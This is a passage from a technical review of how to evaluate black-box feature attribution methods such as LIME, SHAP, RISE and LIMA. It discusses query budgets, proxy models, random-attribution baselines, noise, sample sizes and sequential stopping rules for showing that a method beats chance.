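LIMA leads by a large margin on insertion and deletion, but its query budget is more than three times that of RISE. It also optimizes for almost exactly what those two scores measure. The term with the most weight in its objective rewards regions that, on their own, produce features close to the target class. The term with the second-most weight rewards regions whose removal moves the features away from that class.

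LIMA's lead over RISE shrinks from 39% to 3% when they are scored on μFidelity, which LIMA does not optimise directly. On ResNet-101, HSIC beats LIMA on μFidelity by 0.58 to 0.42, although LIMA is far ahead on insertion. Chen and colleagues caution that μFidelity may not fully capture an attribution's quality, because a network's output isn't necessarily a linear combination of its inputs. That is a fair objection to using μFidelity as the main score, but a second score still helps show how much of a lead comes from optimising the first.

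Direct search is legitimate if the score is what the user wants. For example, someone who needs the shortest passage that preserves a model's answer should search for it. Hase and colleagues argue that if the best solution to a search looks like a bad explanation, the objective is at fault, not the search.

De Cao and colleagues give the example of a model that decides whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. A search for a small set of digits that preserves the answer can return a single 8, even though the model counted every digit. That 8 has excellent sufficiency, but it does not show which features the model used.

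A high score from direct search may also partly reflect a model's odd behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. When Hase and colleagues also trained the models on masked texts, random search's comprehensiveness fell on all five data sets, by up to 24.2 points. They explain that feature sets that push a probability to 0 or 1 are easier to find when masked inputs are unlike the training data.

### Queries, time and tokens

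Methods that use the same number of queries can differ greatly in running time. With 1,000 passes per input, Hase and colleagues took 2.5 hours to explain 500 texts from Evidence Inference with LIME and 5 hours with either random or local search. Integrated Gradients took 11 hours, and Anchors, which looks for a set of words that nearly always preserves the answer, took 17. The search times are for sets of one size, so searching all four sizes would take about 20 hours.

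Part of the difference comes from batching, which means running several masked inputs through the model together. Chen and colleagues point out that batching reduces the delay on one's own machine but not the number of evaluations a commercial provider charges for. Whether the method's own calculations matter depends on the model's speed, as the comparison of ShapleyOG and OddSHAP showed.

Pricing by token can also change the comparison. Suppose a method deletes sentences from a 2,000-token prompt with 100 sentences of equal length. Leave-one-out sends almost the whole prompt every time, so 100 queries use about 198,000 input tokens. Coin-flip masks delete about half the sentences, so 100 queries use about 100,000. For the same input cost, coin-flip masking therefore gets nearly twice as many queries. This advantage disappears if the method replaces each removed token with a placeholder.

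A useful report gives the number of queries and tokens, with time and price as additional figures. Prices and hardware change, but a reader can recompute time and price from the counts.

### When another model answers the queries

A query count is hardest to interpret when a method sends most of its queries to a cheaper model. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* explains an expensive model by running LIME or KernelSHAP on a small proxy model. The method first compares explanations from both models on up to 50 inputs from the task. It accepts the proxy only if a statistical test indicates that the proxy's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's explanations. For each new input, it uses the proxy only if both models give the same answer. Otherwise it runs LIME or KernelSHAP on the expensive model.

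This saves money but doesn't reduce the number of queries, because every explanation still takes 1,000 masks and the checks add more. How much it saves depends on the price assigned to the proxy's queries. The next table shows the cost of explaining GPT-4o this way, averaged over three tasks and both explanation methods.

| Proxy | Cost relative to explaining GPT-4o directly |
|---|---|
| Average accepted model, paid interface | 17% |
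| Cheapest accepted model, paid interface | 13% |
| Cheapest accepted model, run locally and counted as free | 9.5% |

The paper's headline figure is the last one, but a user without a suitable graphics card should expect a figure closer to the other two. The saving also varies by task. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the cost was still 18% even with free local queries, probably because the small models matched GPT-4o less often, which triggered more direct explanations.

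The cost of the initial check also matters. An earlier version of *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* put the overall cost at 11%. In the later version, the only GPT-4o results that changed were those for text generation, and the check's confidence level was lowered from 99% to 95%, which lets it stop sooner. The text-generation task has only 200 questions, so each extra input in the check adds noticeably to the total cost.

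*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* measures how accurately the LIME surrogate predicts GPT-4o's behaviour on masked inputs. Fitting the surrogate with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, instead of GPT-4o reduced faithfulness moderately. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.6% on film-review sentences, from 88.0% to 80.8% on MMLU and from 97.7% to 89.4% on factual questions, so the proxy kept more than 90% of the original accuracy in each case.

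A percentage of the raw score can be misleading, however, because the chance level isn't zero. In one of the paper's applications, the task was to remove as many examples as possible from a prompt while GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tests, random deletion removed 46% of the examples, proxy explanations 55% and GPT-4o's own explanations 60%. The proxy explanations therefore removed more than 90% as many examples as GPT-4o's own, but achieved only about 65% of their gain over random deletion. In another application, finding poisoned examples in a prompt, the proxy explanations achieved at least 93% of the gain, so the loss depends heavily on the application.

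### Missing baselines

A method can look good simply because a comparison omits a baseline it would fail to beat. Fel and colleagues included a random order in their deletion test. Occlusion, the image version of leave-one-out, scored 0.350 on ResNet50V2, worse than the random order's 0.235, and it was also worse than random on the other three networks. Without the random order, readers would see only that occlusion was the weakest method in the table.

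Comparing methods with a random order also reveals weak results from better methods. On EfficientNet, the random order scored 0.124, RISE 0.119, and Grad-CAM, a popular gradient method, 0.130. A ranking that does much worse than random, as occlusion did, is also worth checking for errors such as a reversed sign. The same paper found that occlusion was the best method on text.

Readers can also miss baselines that a paper does report. Kang and colleagues included only the best-performing baselines in the SPEX paper's figures and put the complete results in an appendix, so SHAP's strongly negative scores are easy to overlook. ProxySPEX left out SHAP, so readers who skip the SPEX appendix learn little about how this widely used method compares with the newer ones.

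Focus-LIME's main comparison did not include a random order as a baseline. Adding one would take little work, although a reliable chance level usually requires more than one random order.

### Defaults and tuning

When Fel and colleagues applied their method to text, changing one setting changed whether it beat occlusion. They drew a number between 0 and 1 for each word and removed the word if the number was below 0.5, so about half the words disappeared. On BERT, the signed version of the method had a word-deletion score (lower is better) of 0.598, compared with 0.531 for occlusion. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 improved the method's score to 0.527, slightly better than occlusion's.

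This change alone closed the gap with occlusion. A comparison at the default threshold would have shown that the default was bad for film reviews, but readers could easily have concluded that the method itself was bad. If an evaluator instead chooses the better threshold on the test sentences, the tuned method unfairly gets an advantage that the others lack.

Hase and colleagues tuned their own search methods. For example, they tried four values for the number of parallel local searches and six ways of dividing another search method's budget. But they left LIME's kernel, sampling and regularization at the package defaults. LIME might have done better if they had tuned it similarly, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

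Regularization needs particular care when the query budget is close to the number of features, because unpenalized regression fails there and well-tuned ridge regression does not. A paper that compares a new method with unpenalized regression at such a budget may mostly be measuring the effect of the missing penalty.

A per-explanation budget usually leaves out the queries used for tuning. If tuning takes 100,000 queries, it adds 1,000 queries per explanation when spread over 100 explanations, but only one when spread over 100,000. Evaluators should therefore report tuning queries separately, along with those used for any initial check of a proxy model. Failed calls that have to be repeated also belong in the total if the provider charges for them. A fair tuning procedure tries the same number of settings for every method, on inputs not used in the final test.

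### The case for a fixed budget

Despite these problems, a shared limit is useful because users have spending limits. Someone who can run only 100 queries per answer needs to know which method is best at 100, and a curve that covers 5,000 to 40,000 queries doesn't show that.

A limit is also easy to audit, because a log of calls shows whether a method stayed within it. A claim that one method is more "efficient" is harder to check, since it can rest on a favourable mix of units. Without a limit, a method can win by making more model calls, as LIMA may have done against RISE. Hase and colleagues' budget had flaws, but they stated how they counted passes and reran the test with a smaller budget, so readers can see how the conclusion changes.

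Evaluators should therefore base the query limit on a user's actual constraint and set it before they see the results. Testing at half and double that limit would show whether the winner changes when a user's budget is slightly different.

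## How can an evaluator show that a method has beaten chance?

An evaluator has to show that a method scores above chance by more than the measurement noise. The following procedure works for any of the scores described earlier.

1. Choose one score and its null (its chance level) before looking at any results.
2. Choose a grid of query budgets in proportion to the number of features, such as n/2, n, 2n, 4n and 8n.
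3. At each budget, explain every input several times with different random seeds.
4. Score the explanations on fresh test masks.
5. Score random or shuffled attributions on the same inputs.
6. Average over seeds, subtract the null from the method's score on each input, and compute a 95% confidence interval for the mean advantage. Report the smallest budget from which the interval stays above zero at every larger budget on the grid.

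The interval has to be above zero at the claimed budget and at every larger one, because plain regression can do better with n/2 queries than with n. This requirement also lets an evaluator test five budgets without correcting for the five chances of a false positive, by starting at the largest budget and working down until the first failure. A false claim would require a false positive at the first budget in that sequence where the method has no real advantage, which is no more likely than a false positive in a single test.

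### Choosing the null

An evaluator has to choose the faithfulness score before seeing the results, because choosing it afterward could let them decide which explanation ranks higher. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that different definitions of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations differently.

The score should also test what the explanation is meant to measure. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, tested plain gradients on linear models, where the gradient equals the model's weights. On a score based on removing features, gradients did barely better than random attributions. Removing a feature changes a linear model's output by the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the replacement value, and the gradient leaves out that difference.

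For R², the null is a constant prediction, which scores about zero. For correlations and removal scores, a good null is the method's own attributions, shuffled among the features. Shuffling doesn't change the sizes of the attributions, so it avoids the problem Huang and Chan found with random attributions that were larger than the real ones. If the score uses random test masks, shuffles need no extra queries because the evaluator already has the model's outputs. A removal score needs up to n queries for each new order. To show that a single explanation beats chance at the 5% level, an evaluator needs at least 19 shuffles, and the real attributions must beat all of them.

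The null can also shift when the same model gets a different kind of input. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) tested attributions on text from a different source than the model's training data, and the scores of random attributions rose. In one case, random attributions scored 0.27 on comprehensiveness, higher than attention weights (0.22) and DeepLIFT (0.25). The paper recommends using a method on such text only if it scores above random attributions.

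### Which noise do more queries remove?

A larger query budget reduces only some of the noise in a faithfulness score.

| Source of noise | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Random masks used to build the explanation | A larger query budget, or averaging scores over seeds |
| Random test masks | More test masks |
| Choice of inputs | More inputs |
| Model outputs that vary between identical queries | Repeating the queries |
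| Random orders used for the null | More random orders |

Noise from test masks usually takes the least compute to reduce, because every method, budget and seed can share the same test outputs. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed and R² is about 0.5, the standard error of R² on one input is about 0.07 with 100 test masks and 0.02 with 1,000. Averaging over many inputs reduces this error further, so 100 masks per input are often enough to compare averages.

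Some hosted models return slightly different probabilities for the same input. If this noise makes up 20% of the variance in the test outputs, even a perfect prediction of the model's average output has an R² of only 0.8. Querying each test mask five times and averaging the results raises that limit to 0.95. Evaluators can measure the noise by sending the full input 20 times before they start.

Setting a random seed may not control all the randomness in an explainer. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP with different samples of the background data used to fill in missing features. In one example, two runs on the same loan decision shared none of their top three features. The setting for KernelSHAP's masks had no effect in their setup, so they could not attribute all of the variation to the background data. They also found that summarizing the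 background data by clustering made the explanations more stable but could move them far from those based on the full data, so agreement between runs is not evidence of accuracy.

Noise can also look like an effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) replaced exact ages with age bands and measured how much the attribution of age changed in 120 explanations of an income classifier. LIME's attributions changed in all six versions of the test, but only two versions produced a larger change than rerunning LIME with a new seed.

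Patel's statistics are a good model for faithfulness tests. For each input, Patel took the median over repeated runs and compared these medians in pairs. Patel computed confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resampled whole inputs, since several runs on one input are not independent. If half the variance in a score comes from differences between inputs and half from seeds, five runs on each of 20 inputs have a standard error about 1.7 times as large as single runs on 100 inputs. An evaluator who treats the 100 repeated runs as independent will report an interval that is far too narrow.

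### The cost of a noisy score

Infidelity is a score that needs many queries. It measures the average squared difference between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change when random noise is added to the input. Iselborn and colleagues computed it for skin-lesion images using samples of 20 to 640 perturbations, drawing 64 samples of each size. They used 640 model evaluations per image because the scores of different methods overlapped heavily.

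The alternative, Directed Prediction Change, needs only 40 model queries. It replaces features with a baseline value in 20 steps, once from the highest attribution down and once from the lowest up. If the attribution and the change to the feature have opposite signs, it reverses the sign of the resulting change in output. This makes the score suitable for methods such as gradients, which describe what happens when a feature increases. The score uses no random sampling, and the median running time fell from 5,714 seconds to 577.

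The saving in queries depends on how many explanations the evaluator compares. Infidelity's perturbations don't depend on the attributions, so an evaluator can store the 640 outputs for an image and reuse them to score every explanation of it. Directed Prediction Change needs new queries for each ranking, so it takes more queries than infidelity with stored outputs once there are more than 16 explanations per image. Iselborn and colleagues compared 1,536 settings of LIME alone on each image model. Using the same perturbations for every method also cancels some of the noise in the differences between them, so two methods may be distinguishable even if their ranges overlap.

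A score computed without random sampling still varies between inputs, and it may measure something different from a sampled score. A good explanation has low infidelity and a high Directed Prediction Change, so the two should be negatively correlated. Across LIME settings, their rank correlation ranged from −0.83 on one model to +0.70 on another.

### How many inputs are enough?

The number of inputs needed depends on the mean advantage over the null, δ, and on its standard deviation between inputs, σ. For an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the 5% level, it is about

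N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

If the mean advantage is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.2, an evaluator needs about 87 inputs to detect the advantage, or 90 by an exact calculation for a t-test. Halving the advantage quadruples the number of inputs needed, so detecting 0.03 takes about 350.

Repeating explanations lowers only the part of σ that comes from random seeds. The next table again uses the assumption that half of the variance comes from seeds.

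| Explanations per input | Inputs needed | Total explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 87 |
| 3 | 58 | 174 |
| 5 | 52 | 260 |
| 20 | 46 | 920 |

If the only aim is to show that a method beats chance on average, new inputs are a better use of queries than new seeds. Repeating some inputs with different seeds is still worthwhile, because most users run an explanation once and need to know how much it could have differed with another seed.

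*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) shows that a small sample can be enough when the advantage is large. On 30 sales series, removing data points in SHAP's order changed the forecast faster than removing them in random order. The mean gap was 0.217 with a t-statistic of 4.95, which implies a standard deviation of 0.24 and a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.31. With the same spread, 30 series would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a gap of 0.06. The result comes from a single seed for SHAP's background data. If all 30 series used the same background sample, the t-test could not detect an error in that sample, because it would have affected every series.

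### One input can ruin a mean R²

The calculation above suits correlations and most removal scores, but not R², which has no lower limit. Suppose a method has an R² of 0.5 on 99 inputs and −60 on one. Its mean R² is about −0.1, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 1.1, so the method seems no better than chance even though it beats a constant prediction on 99 of the 100 inputs.

Scores as low as −60 can occur when masking hardly changes the model's output, because even a small level error is then large relative to that change.

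The median in this example is 0.5, which describes the typical input much better than the mean. But the median would also be 0.5 if the method scored −60 on 49 of the 100 inputs. Evaluators should therefore report the mean, the median and the share of inputs with an R² above zero. A sign test can check whether that share is more than half. With 100 inputs, at least 61 must have an R² above zero for the result to be significant at the 5% level. If the true share is 65%, about 85 inputs give an 80% chance of detecting that it is more than half.

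An evaluator can also add up the squared errors over all inputs and divide by the sum of the variances. Inputs whose output barely changes then have little influence on the result, but those with the most variable outputs dominate it.

### Above chance on average, but weak for a single input

A method can clearly beat chance over a data set even if its individual explanations are hard to tell from random ones. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) explained Rashomon sets, which are groups of models with nearly equal accuracy. One set had 16 models of Californian house prices and the other had 27 models of wine quality. They shifted each feature by the same amount and computed the rank correlation between the sizes of the features' attributions and the sizes of the resulting changes in output. Random attributions gave a correlation of about zero.

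| Data set | Features | SHAP | LIME | Standard deviation of random attributions on one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 8 | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.38 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 0.290 | 0.313 | 0.32 |

The last column follows from the number of features. On wine quality, the average SHAP explanation scores 0.29, which is less than one standard deviation above chance for a single input. Averaging over 100 inputs reduces the standard deviation of random attributions to 0.03, so the same score is then far above chance. The average is good evidence that SHAP's rankings contain information about these models, but a single explanation of one wine is much weaker evidence.

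Spieker and colleagues also checked, for pairs of models with different top features, whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than to the other's. With SHAP, 76% of pairs failed this test on house prices and 66% on wine quality. If both comparisons were coin flips, 75% would fail, so the results are close to chance. They suggest that when SHAP gives two equally accurate models different top features, the difference is often weak evidence of how the models behave.

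### Importance passed, but direction did not

Testing several methods on several scores produces some significant results by luck. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports more than 30 tests in its uncorrected tables. Two had a p-value below 0.05, where chance alone would produce one or two.

Xie and Al-Moubayed used a sparse autoencoder to extract internal features from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They trained two classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features and computed SHAP values for the classifiers. They then increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

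The main test used 116 features. Importance is the rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP value and the size of its effect on GPT-2. Direction is the same correlation with signs included. The q-values are p-values after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

| Classifier | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
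| Linear | 0.256 (q = 0.011) | −0.054 (q = 0.56) |
| Small neural network | 0.279 (q = 0.009) | −0.157 (q = 0.16) |

The number of features was barely sufficient, since detecting a correlation of 0.26 with 80% power takes about 118. Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran tests with 20 randomly chosen features, each of which had only about a 20% chance of detecting such a correlation. For the linear classifier, one draw of 20 gave an importance of −0.083, while the average over ten draws was 0.264. None of the 80 tests in this series was significant after correction, but that is weak evidence against SHAP because each test used so few features.

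Averaging the SHAP values probably caused the failure on direction. For a linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the test sentences and in the background sentences. Both sets came from the same data, so the sign of that difference is largely accidental. The classifier's weights, which don't depend on this difference, had a directional correlation of 0.410. More queries would not have helped, since the SHAP values for the linear classifier were already exact.

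The study also shows that a random null can be too easy to beat. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP values with the effects of removing features from single sentences, the correlation was 0.414 for the linear classifier. Many features were inactive in the sentence, so removing them could have no effect. Among active features only, the correlation fell to 0.202. A fairer null would shuffle the attributions among the active features, so that a method gets no credit merely for separating active features from inactive ones.

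### Stopping when an explanation is certain enough

Users who explain one input at a time can let the results decide how many queries to make. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give each attribution a credible interval, a range that should contain its true value with a stated probability. After S initial queries, they estimate how many more are needed:

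G = 4s² / (w × (W/1.96)²) − S

Here s² is the surrogate's mean squared error, w is the average weight of a mask, and W is the desired margin of error at the 95% level. For example, if every mask has weight 1, the mean squared error is 0.04 and the desired margin is 0.05, the total is about 246 queries, so a user who has already made 100 needs about 146 more. Halving the desired margin would quadruple the total number of queries.

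With 100 masks, BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained the values estimated from 10,000 masks in 91% to 97% of cases. Images of the digit 4 needed between 200 and 20,000 additional masks, depending on the image and the desired margin. A fixed budget would therefore waste queries on some images and be too small for others.

An explanation can have a narrow interval and still be unfaithful. Slack and colleagues proved that as the number of queries grows, the uncertainty about the attributions falls to zero, but the surrogate keeps whatever error comes from its linear form. In an extreme case, a language model might give the same answer to every randomly masked version of a long contract. All the attributions would then be zero with almost no uncertainty, and the rule would stop early with an explanation that contains no information.

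Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, stop sampling when the top K features are in the right order with a chosen probability. They warn against sampling until an ordinary test becomes significant, because each look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced looks at the 5% level, the overall false-positive rate is about 14%.

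They propose two solutions. **SPRT-SHAP** uses a sequential test that remains valid however often the user checks. **StableSHAP** uses an ordinary test, but if it cannot separate two features, it discards their samples and draws new ones. The new sample size for each feature is about

(1.96 / gap)² × (sum of the two features' sampling variances)

at the 5% level. For Shapley values of 0.30 and 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.2 per sample, that is about 770 samples for each feature. Resampling isn't practical for KernelSHAP, which uses every mask for every feature.

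In tests on five tabular data sets, both methods kept the error rate within the chosen limit whenever they returned a result. SPRT-SHAP usually failed to verify the order of the top five features within its budget. When Goldwasser and Hooker checked ordinary Shapley estimates on German credit data at the 5% level, they could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. Near-ties take many queries to resolve, and a user may not care which of two almost equal features comes first.

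A more recent rule, in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), stops once the lower confidence limits of the selected parts' Shapley values add up to a chosen total. Knowing Shapley values with certainty isn't enough to establish faithfulness. To conclude that the selected parts preserve the model's behaviour, the paper also has to assume that removing the others lowers the value by at most their combined Shapley values plus a fixed error.

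A user can test faithfulness by setting aside some queries as test masks and stopping when the lower confidence limit of R² rises above zero. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the user can fix the number of checks in advance and divide the 5% among them, so that five checks get 1% each. This works best for explanations that are well above chance. With 100 test masks and an R² of 0.2, the margin of error for a single check at the 5% level is already about 0.14.

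### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, though it is not an agreed standard. Several items cover the choices that define an explanation, such as the model output, the features and what replaces a missing feature. For methods that use random masks, they also ask researchers to report the sampling strategy, number of samples, random seeds, variance of the estimates and, where feasible, evidence of convergence. They ask that studies report at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and say which known problems could affect the results.

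One item is a sanity check that randomizes the model's weights or its training labels to see whether the explanations change. Most black-box users can't run this check because they can only query the model, but they can still shuffle the attributions.

The checklist omits the score of random attributions, the number of inputs and results at several budgets, all of which a reader needs to judge whether a method has beaten chance. One of Sarpong and Commey's examples of good reporting gives an infidelity of 0.012 for a credit-risk model. A reader can't tell whether 0.012 is good without the infidelity of shuffled attributions on the same loan records.
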